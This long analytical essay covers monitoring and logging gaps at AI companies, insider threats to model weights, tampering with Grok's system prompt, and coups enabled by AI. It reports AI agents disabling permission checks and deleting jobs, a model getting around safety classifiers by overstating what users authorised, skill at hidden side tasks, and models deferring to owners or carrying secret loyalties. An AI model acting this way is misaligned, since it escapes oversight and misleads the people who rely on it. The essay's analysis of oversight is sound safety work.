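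The employee's agent was also unusually easy to catch, because people notice when their jobs disappear. If it had instead copied a file or changed a line in a dataset, nobody would have investigated, and the gap in the log might have stayed unknown. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it says would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. When Anthropic wrote the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters.

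### Eleven months of contractor traffic

AI companies pay many contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. Outside vendors vet Anthropic's contractors, who do this work on dedicated platforms. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with building biological weapons. These classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractor platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges.

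The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that this traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

A company can have good reasons to turn off a filter. For example, researchers studying what a model can reveal about pathogens have to see its answers. Logging would not have interfered with their work, so there was no reason to turn it off too. The yage.ai post recommends separating logging from blocking, so that no blocking setting can affect the logs, and regularly testing the filter with a fake message it should catch. If Anthropic had sent one forbidden question through the contractor platforms each week and checked for the warning, it would have found the fault in the first week instead of the eleventh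 month.

The vetting did not make up for the missing filter. Anthropic concluded that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". Anthropic uses "CB-1" for the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

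The contractors were exempt from monitoring but not from logging in the wider sense, because Anthropic still had their conversations and could review them a year later. It had no comparable record for the trusted employee on the sensitive cluster, so it could not review that employee's activity.

### What the later review found

For the review, Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

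Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were dual-use, meaning the information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence that contractors were not openly asking for weapons in large numbers, because software checked every message and people read every flagged transcript that had no innocent explanation. It is weaker evidence that nobody misused the model at all, partly because it relied on one AI model, Sonnet 5, to spot harmful messages. People read only what Sonnet 5 flagged, so they would not have seen a harmful conversation that it missed.

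Red-teaming is also good cover for misuse, because the job consists of asking for forbidden things, and a sample of 30 transcripts could miss it. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts (5%) had contained a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 19 about one time in five.

The argument from short conversations is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation to customers of its 30-day retention rule, which is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Each contractor averaged about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months, which is a lot of contact even if each conversation was brief. A review that marks transcripts one at a time could miss a pattern across many of them. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated work over weeks. If so, it makes more sense to review by person than by transcript.

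Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of the flagged transcripts, or 63%, but according to The Next Web, none of these were among the 92 that staff read. Most were probably ordinary safety work. But the review treated a message's coming from an Anthropic team as an explanation for its content, which would be a mistake if the sender were a rogue employee. Reading a random 30 of the 757 would have taken little extra time.

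No review could replace the missing warnings, because a working filter could have stopped a dangerous answer or flagged a contractor that same week. A year later, Anthropic could find out what the model had told someone, but it could no longer stop that person from using the answer.

### Two changes to Anthropic's risk ratings

The discovery also led Anthropic to correct its earlier risk report. In February, it had rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". The contractor platforms were running without filters at the time, but Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk. It now rates the risk at that time as "low". Anthropic added that the gap made it more likely that there were other similar problems it didn't know about.

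The August report also raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed this change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests; the contractor traffic did not cause it. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

Missing records can make a company look safer than it is. In February, Anthropic had no flagged contractor conversations on record because the setting had stopped the system from recording any. The lack of warnings was therefore not evidence of good behaviour.

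Anthropic reported these failures voluntarily and in unusual detail, and The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable. But Anthropic also decided what to leave out. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions. After 24 minutes, Claude found the section it reviewed largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents. It thought Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Claude also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because it was a Claude model reviewing a judgement about Claude models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so.

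### The argument for logging everyone

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that AI companies should log all internal use of their models, even by staff they trust. This seems wasteful at first, since Anthropic presumably let the employee on the sensitive cluster work there because it trusted them, and nobody has suggested that they did anything wrong.

The incident is still a good argument for Adler's rule. Anthropic trusted the employee, but the jobs were deleted by a sub-agent that the employee may never have seen. An agent has the same access as whoever started it, but its judgement may be much worse. A stolen account raises a similar problem, because the system treats the thief as the trusted colleague. The people a company trusts most also tend to have the most access, including to model weights, so exempting them removes the record where a mistake would do the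 most damage.

A log can also protect employees. After a large deletion, colleagues will want to know whether the employee ordered it, and this one had no transcript to show that they hadn't.

Companies also have to log work as it happens, before they know whether the log will matter, because nobody can log it afterward. Monitoring, by contrast, can start with the riskiest work and expand later, and a better model can reread old transcripts, as Sonnet 5 did with the contractors' messages.

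### Privacy, research speed and cost

Staff have reasons to object to logging. People tell an AI assistant things they would not put in an email to their manager, including half-formed ideas, doubts about a colleague and questions about their health. Cawley (2026) reported in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs...* that Anthropic itself has warned that leaders who push AI on their workers can make them feel watched. An employee might also use the company's model to draft a letter warning a regulator about the company, and a complete log would give the company's leaders a copy.

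That argument concerns who may read the log. The company could keep staff transcripts out of managers' reach, let reviewers open one only after a warning or an incident, and record each time they do. Anthropic already promises its customers similar protections for their prompts. Under Brin's reciprocity, the company would also notify the employee each time. NIST's caution about recording individual staff applies to keystrokes and web browsing. An agent's actions on a shared cluster are far less personal, and a company could log them in full while taking more care with private chatbot conversations.

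Research speed is a better argument against blocking than against logging. A filter that stops an agent mid-experiment delays the researcher, and false alarms add to the delay. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built new controls, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. Saving a copy of a transcript doesn't cause this kind of delay. But making every new tool and improvised script send its records to the log takes engineering work, and researchers who build tools quickly will be tempted to put it off.

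Cost also depends on whether a company examines the text or only stores it. If the 133 million contractor exchanges took up five kilobytes each, at a guess, they would all fit on a good laptop's disk. Agents' trajectories are much longer, but storing them is still cheap compared with the chips that produced them. Having a powerful model read every trajectory uses those same chips, which probably helps explain why Anthropic only samples its traffic. Human attention is even scarcer, judging by the 50 trajectories a week.

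A dishonest employee with access to a complete log could also steal years of research at once. The precautions that protect customers' stored prompts would help prevent this.

These objections are good reasons to restrict who reads the log and to avoid running the most expensive monitor over every line, but none of them justifies keeping no record of an agent with access to sensitive systems. Trusted staff could reasonably be exempt from routine human review, as some customers are, while the company still logs their agents' actions.

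### What Anthropic has extended since August

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to most of the remaining work that staff give to agents running its strongest models. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls would address cases like the deleted jobs, in which old instructions weakened the safeguards without anyone deciding to. Anthropic had also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

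It also changed how it monitors tests of new models. Previously it monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for the rest it generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A new classifier checks whether a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

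The wider monitoring has already caught behaviour like that in the unlogged incident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started sub-agents with permission checks disabled. In other rare cases it worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. This time Anthropic had transcripts, from which it could conclude that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

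The 0.01% rate applies only to monitored use. Anthropic says it monitors "most" agents, which is more than it could claim in July, but the rate can't be applied to the rest if they do different work or run with weaker safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so the rate may be too low even for monitored use.

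## Insiders who could copy model weights or work without a log

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, where the company that built it has no filters, monitors or logs. Employees, contractors, executives and other insiders with authorised access are best placed to do this. Few such thefts from AI companies have become public, so most of what researchers know about insiders comes from nuclear plants, spy agencies and banks.

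### Ignored warnings and trusted colleagues

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects mistakes that organisations have made in handling insider threats, as lessons for people who guard nuclear material. The organisations had often received a warning. In a Carnegie Mellon study of computer sabotage cited in the guide, 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague, but their employers had ignored the signs.

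Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, after years of openly defending suicide bombers. The army kept detailed files on its officers only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved. The evaluations passed on to Hasan's next post were all positive. Two offices of a counter-terrorism task force knew about his emails to a foreign terrorist, but each thought the other was watching for more. The army had destroyed some of the relevant records too early, and nobody was clearly responsible for reading the rest.

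Bunn and Sagan also warn of the "halo effect", in which managers assume that an employee they like is trustworthy. The chief guard of Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan official, had worked with the family for seven years when he killed Karzai in 2011. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. The nearest equivalent to a guard at an AI company is the security engineer who runs the monitoring.

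Insiders also learn where the gaps are. A Russian nuclear institute had two radiation detectors on the way to its vault, but it switched off the more sensitive one on Thursdays because work in the next building triggered it. Any employee planning a theft would have known to choose a Thursday. An insider at an AI company could likewise exploit a team or tool that the company never logs.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. To catch someone like Hanssen, an organisation has to log searches of its security records and have somebody else read the log.

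Carnegie Mellon has been giving employers similar advice for two decades. The first edition of its guide, *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005), recommends logging and auditing what employees do online and taking extra care with system administrators. The seventh edition (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents and counts both carelessness and malice as insider threats.

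The Carnegie Mellon collection contains only people whom a court convicted or found liable, so it leaves out insiders nobody caught and innocent employees who behaved in similar ways. A manager therefore can't use the 97% figure to estimate how likely a worrying employee is to be dangerous.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal hacking groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations.

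To guard against insiders, RAND advised keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, and running a programme to detect insider threats. Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in its 2025 safety framework to describe how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is part of the company's own scale and is not the same as RAND's level 3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic introduced these protections with Claude Opus 4, partly to stop people from obtaining weights illicitly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that they cover attacks by criminals, activist hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not by sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

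Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Skill is not part of the definition, so an engineer of average ability qualifies if she can request an hour on such a system. The exclusion covers nearly everyone who could copy the weights without breaking in. As worded, it might also cover some staff at the cloud companies whose machines run Claude.

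The exclusion was still there in August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that month that no frontier AI developer currently meets the higher standard. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' security, so its claim about them is an informed opinion, but a company has little reason to admit that it falls short itself unless it is true.

Anthropic does not exempt these insiders from its logs. It applies controls to them but does not claim that the controls would stop them. Outsiders can't easily judge how close the controls come to stopping them, because Anthropic lists ten controls for protecting weights and redacts its caveats on six without identifying which.

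### Two-party approval and central logging

One of the ten controls is two-party approval. An Anthropic employee who wants access to model weights needs a second employee to approve the request. Staff with privileged cloud accounts also have to prove their identity again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen login.

Another control is central logging, which collects records from many systems so that software can look for unusual patterns. The engineer's request and a large file transfer the same evening might each look normal alone, but software that checks both records can connect them. If the central log is also beyond the engineer's control, as NIST recommends, she can't delete the records of her actions from it.

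Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. In a hypothetical case, copying two terabytes of weights at ten megabytes a second would take more than two days. The limit gives reviewers time to act on an alert if someone reads it before the copying finishes.

The second approver may stop paying attention. Anthropic has seen this with Claude Code, which usually asks its user before running an unfamiliar command. The company found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because so few commands are malicious. An engineer who approves twenty honest requests from colleagues every week could easily become just as inattentive.

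Two insiders can also work together. Bunn and Sagan report that insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, but none of the nuclear security experts in a survey they cite rated a conspiracy as highly credible.

A criminal can also force both people to cooperate. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. Vetting could not have prevented the robbery, because taking hostages works on loyal staff too. An approval log would have listed both managers without showing that anyone had threatened them.

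These controls also depend on the company noticing a problem. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a collection platform to get a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks. The contractors did not get the weights or any customer data.

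### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still employed at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

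Google had logs that covered this period. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google detected a further upload in early December 2023, and an investigator questioned Ding. He said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his network activity history only at the end of December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then found the earlier uploads, about nineteen months after they had begun.

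The Department of Justice says that Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and the indictment dates his resignation to 26 December. If Google had searched the full history when it first questioned him, it might have cut off his access before that download.

Another of Google's records, its office entry log, was false. The indictment says that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a US office on days when he was in China, so he appeared to be at work. Google discovered this from its security cameras, a second record that Ding did not control, which is a good argument against relying on one log.

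At the trial in January 2026, his lawyer argued that Google and prosecutors were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury. "That is not a crime" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

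In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage charges. He found that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Google's logs could prove that files had left its network, but not whom Ding meant to help.

The theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

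### An alleged request for accounts without logs

Google had a log but searched it late. Daniel Berulis, a computer specialist at the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), alleged a worse problem in a sworn declaration in April 2025. He said that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, were to receive accounts with the highest level of access, and that the agency was not to log what they did. The NLRB handles disputes between employers, workers and unions, and its files include confidential testimony. Berulis also reported an unusual flow of data out of the agency's network and said that some monitoring tools were off.

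The NLRB denied this. Its spokesman said that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach.

Investigators would have found little or nothing in the logs whether the accounts never existed or existed but nobody logged them. Other records, such as logs of new accounts and of changes to the logging settings, could help distinguish the two cases, as long as the people under suspicion could not edit those records.

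The gap that left an Anthropic employee unlogged seems to have been unplanned, whereas Berulis described a decision to exempt particular people because of who they were. Two-party approval offers little protection against such a decision, because an administrator who fears losing his job may approve the request. He needs someone outside the chain of command he can report the request to, and a rule that nobody in the agency can waive.

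### Thirty false alarms for three thieves

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, 3 of whom intend to steal something. Its monitoring software flags 90% of malicious people and only 1% of innocent ones, which would be very good performance.

| | Malicious staff | Innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 | 2,997 |
| Flagged | 2.7 | about 30 |
| Not flagged | 0.3 | about 2,967 |

The software produces about 33 alerts, and about 30 of them point to innocent people. A flagged employee has roughly a one in twelve chance of being malicious, compared with one in a thousand for staff in general. The alert is therefore useful, but a manager who treats it as proof will usually be wrong.

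The problem grows with repeated checks. If the software checks everyone once a month and its errors are independent, it will flag about 340 innocent people at least once in a year. For a single check to produce as many true alerts as false ones, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, both checks would flag about 2.4 malicious people and 0.3 innocent ones. But an engineer who works at night because she has a new baby may trigger alerts for both odd hours and odd locations, so the real improvement will be smaller.

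Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents shows how many alerts a company may have to discard. Anthropic reported that in February 2026, a Claude model checking agents' work flagged about 10,000 possible problems a week. An automatic filter removed some of these, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. In a test, the model had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, close to the 90% in the example. In real use, neither the model nor the staff found any action that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic feared.

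People who receive too many false alarms stop responding. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking them. Bunn and Sagan add that armed guards inside the building heard hammering and ignored it because they thought it was construction work.

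A company should use the same arithmetic to decide how to treat the people it flags. An alert justifies checking whether the employee's project needed the file and whether somebody approved the access, which an investigator can do without reading private messages. If these checks explain the access, the company should close the case and keep the alert out of the employee's personnel file. Otherwise, several hundred innocent people a year would have a record of suspicion that might affect their next promotion.

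False accusations can also create insider threats. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute with the employer. If security staff interrogate an engineer over a routine download, she has a new grievance and still has her access.

Access to weights is a fairer reason for closer monitoring than nationality, and a more useful one, because a thief needs that access. Cases like Ding's may lead companies to focus on staff with ties to China, but nearly all of those staff are innocent too, so this would mostly shift the false alarms onto them. The US government charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, with stealing weapons designs to share with China. It never proved this in court, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

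Reducing the number of people with access, as RAND advises, also makes monitoring fairer. If only 150 people can reach the weights, a 1% error rate produces one or two false alarms per check, and the company can investigate each one properly. Exempting senior staff reduces errors much less, since leaving out 100 executives would prevent only about one false alarm per check.

### AI models as insiders

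Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* proposes that the US government apply its insider-risk rules to AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that models are now used on classified military networks. They have authorised access and could leak or damage information, deliberately or by mistake. US policy describes the risk from human insiders in the same way. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model.

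Apollo wants agencies to test each model by trying to provoke misconduct in the setting where it will work. Agencies would then monitor the model continuously, block harmful actions promptly and tighten its controls as they learn more. Apollo bases this on how the government treats staff with security clearances, whom it vets continuously and monitors on all classified government networks.

It is reasonable to check a model more heavily than a person, and Apollo goes too far in calling the risks from the two "functionally indistinguishable". Three thieves among 3,000 employees each have their own motives, so the company learns little about the rest by catching one. If 3,000 agents are copies of one model, a flaw in one may be present in all of them, and one confirmed case of sabotage is a reason to restrict every copy. A company can also test a model thousands of times before giving it access,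 and can read all its work without intruding on a private life.

Apollo worries that governments check people more thoroughly than models. AI companies can have the opposite problem. Anthropic uses security software to look for malicious insiders on its servers and staff devices, but its standard for protecting weights still leaves out the people with the most access to them. If an agent needs approval to open the weights and its access is recorded in a log it can't change, the same should at least apply to a research director or chief executive with equal access.

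When an employee is exempt from monitoring, the AI agents they use can be exempt too. In February, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code covered more than 90% of employees and checked at least 10% of their agents' code edits and commands. A fairly small minority had opted out, some because they worked with customers' data and the monitor could not yet protect its privacy. Those employees' agents therefore went unmonitored during that work.

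## Staff and leaders who can change how a deployed model behaves

An employee can misuse a model without stealing it. Anyone who can edit the instructions a company gives its chatbot can change its answers to every user at once, usually without users seeing the edit. In 2025, changes of this kind caused three public scandals at xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company behind the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk, who headed xAI, also controlled X, the social network where Grok replies to users' posts.

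### The system prompt

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The model receives it before the user's first message and gives it priority over what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a model whose system prompt forbids copyrighted content, which should refuse when a user asks for a picture of the video-game characters Mario and Luigi. The nine Anthropic prompts collected for the paper averaged about 11,700 characters, or roughly four pages.

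Retraining a model is slow, but an edit to the system prompt takes effect immediately. This lets a company correct a fault within hours, but it also lets an employee introduce one just as fast.

Most companies keep these prompts confidential, and some tell the model not to reveal them. The companies want to protect their methods and stop users from finding ways around the safety rules. As a result, a user who gets a strange answer can't tell whether it came from the model's training or from an instruction someone recently added to the prompt.

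### February 2025: the line about Musk and Trump

Days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

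Babuschkin said the system was working as it should because xAI left its prompts open. He had a point, since users caught a change that xAI's own review had missed. But xAI had not yet published the prompt, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to keep Grok from pasting the prompt into answers by accident.

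He also said that Musk "was not involved at any point". Outsiders could not check this. Even xAI's internal edit history could not fully settle it, because an edit history shows whose account made a change but not whether someone asked for it.

### May 2025: the change that bypassed review

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated posts. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern.

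Late the next day, xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic (The Star, *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial*, 2025). The company admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It did not name the employee or explain how the change got through (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*).

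Only xAI could see the edit to the prompt, although Grok's replies were public on X. The closest thing to a public copy of the prompt was text that Grok produced when someone asked for it, which is weak evidence because models can make up such text. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that X then appeared to delete the replies systematically, which would have removed much of the public's evidence.

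People noticed the May change within hours because it was so clumsy. If it had changed only Grok's answers about South Africa, many readers might have mistaken them for its ordinary opinion.

### July 2025: old instructions return

Late on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's account on X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users again saw the behaviour but not the code change that caused it.

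Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised and explained more fully at the end of the week, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update had brought back instructions xAI no longer meant to use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines through ablations (removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops). One line told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Two others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. These lines led Grok to join in when a thread was hateful.

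The explanation is plausible and unusually specific. However, nobody outside xAI could repeat the test on the same system.

### xAI's three remedies

xAI made three promises after the May incident, and the July incident was an early test of them. The company said it would publish its system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

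Stricter review is a sensible safeguard against an employee acting alone, much like two-party approval for access to model weights. But xAI said the July failure came from a code update that reactivated old text, so a reviewer of the new code might not have seen any offensive sentence in it. Review is also a weaker check on the company's owner than on a junior engineer.

The monitoring was little better. The update went live at about 11 p.m. in California, and xAI said it noticed the bad replies the following morning. If the round-the-clock team was already working, it left Grok running through the night and most of the next day.

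xAI had put its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated history of every change. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people was not in that history. Less than two months after promising openness, xAI had blamed that line without ever having published it. Willison noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended publishing them automatically whenever a new version went live.

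### What a published prompt proves

A published prompt proves that xAI endorsed a particular text on a particular date, which is useful even if nobody can confirm that Grok runs on it. Published prompts let Neumann and colleagues follow xAI's edits over one week in July 2025. On 9 July the company deleted a line encouraging well-supported "politically incorrect" claims, and on 12 July it added a similar one. On 15 July it removed a passage that allowed vulgarity.

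Critics can also quote the text against the company. During a later scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is culpable in Grok's undressing fiasco* cited a published instruction to Grok that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply someone underage.

The published text can still differ from what the model receives. xAI's files are written in Jinja, a template language that lets a program fill in blanks before sending the text to the model, so readers of the template may not see what goes into them. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) noted that these leave out the descriptions of the model's tools and don't apply to its programming interface. A company would need stronger evidence, such as public logs of software versions, to prove that a published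 text is the one in use.

Even a complete and accurate prompt does not show how a model was trained. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI reportedly had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected further training or adjustments to the model's output. Grok 2 and Grok 3 gave the same softened answer, so the cause may have been something they shared, such as a search system, but outsiders could not tell. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about these other controls.

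Sometimes a model behaves in a way nobody seems to have asked for. In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it searched for what Musk had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that its official prompt contained no instruction to do this and included one to consult sources from all sides. Willison (2025) thought the most likely explanation was that Grok was drawing on the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He recorded that xAI responded by adding a public line saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", so the prompt history shows the fix but not the problem it addressed.

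In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta warned in May 2025 that publishing prompts might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. She wanted companies to disclose whenever they adjust a model by hand after a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision. These disclosures would cover changes made through training as well as changes to the prompt, and would include the reason for each change, which an edit history often leaves out.

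### Whether the prompts are still current

xAI promised to keep its published prompts up to date. In September 2026, the list of projects on SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that it had last updated the prompts on 18 November 2025. It had updated several other projects on the same page in August and September.

In the meantime, the company had released new models. *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) reported one launch on 12 August, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the next on 21 September. The public record is probably out of date, because a company that once edited a prompt three times in a week is unlikely to be running Grok 4.6 on one from the previous November. The page doesn't explain why the updates stopped.

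Anthropic is largely alone in publishing its chatbot's system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only two of the eight companies it compared, Anthropic and xAI, published prompts for their chatbots. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab to do so. The EU's code of practice for AI asks the companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That may give regulators a copy, but it would not give one to users.

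### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts after showing them real examples. About 43% had already known that they existed, 45% had suspected it and 12% had not known. Some 89% wanted at least some transparency, but only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary.

More than half (55%) wanted information when the system was updated. In the Grok cases, a notice that the instructions had changed would have helped users see where to look. It would have helped less in July, when xAI did not realise at first that it had restored the old instructions.

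Most participants (73%) accepted that publishing prompts could create security problems, and 40% saw a danger that people would use them as political weapons. 79% wanted some influence over the prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. One participant worried that companies might steer a model towards answers that serve the companies' interests.

The sample was small, and 44% of participants used AI every day, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. People may also support transparency in a survey and never open the page. But a disclosure can work without many readers. In February 2025, a few curious users got the line about Musk and Trump removed.

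### How leaders could use AI to seize power

Grok's critics worried about a chatbot that flattered its owner. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what leaders could do with far more capable systems. It starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse.

They also expect AI to surpass the best human experts in skills that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If these systems can replace the people whose cooperation a leader needs, and will obey orders those people would refuse, a small group or even one person could take over a country. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary by Forethought, which published the work, says this could happen even in established democracies and names leaders of AI projects, heads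 of state and military officials as the people most likely to try.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI raises the risk of a coup. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Somebody could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users or its government while working for someone else. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. AI companies already use unreleased models internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, though that alone is far from a coup.

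Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, a mild and apparently accidental example of a model deferring to its owner. Users noticed because they could see the searches. Someone who deliberately built a secret loyalty into a model would try to avoid leaving any such sign.

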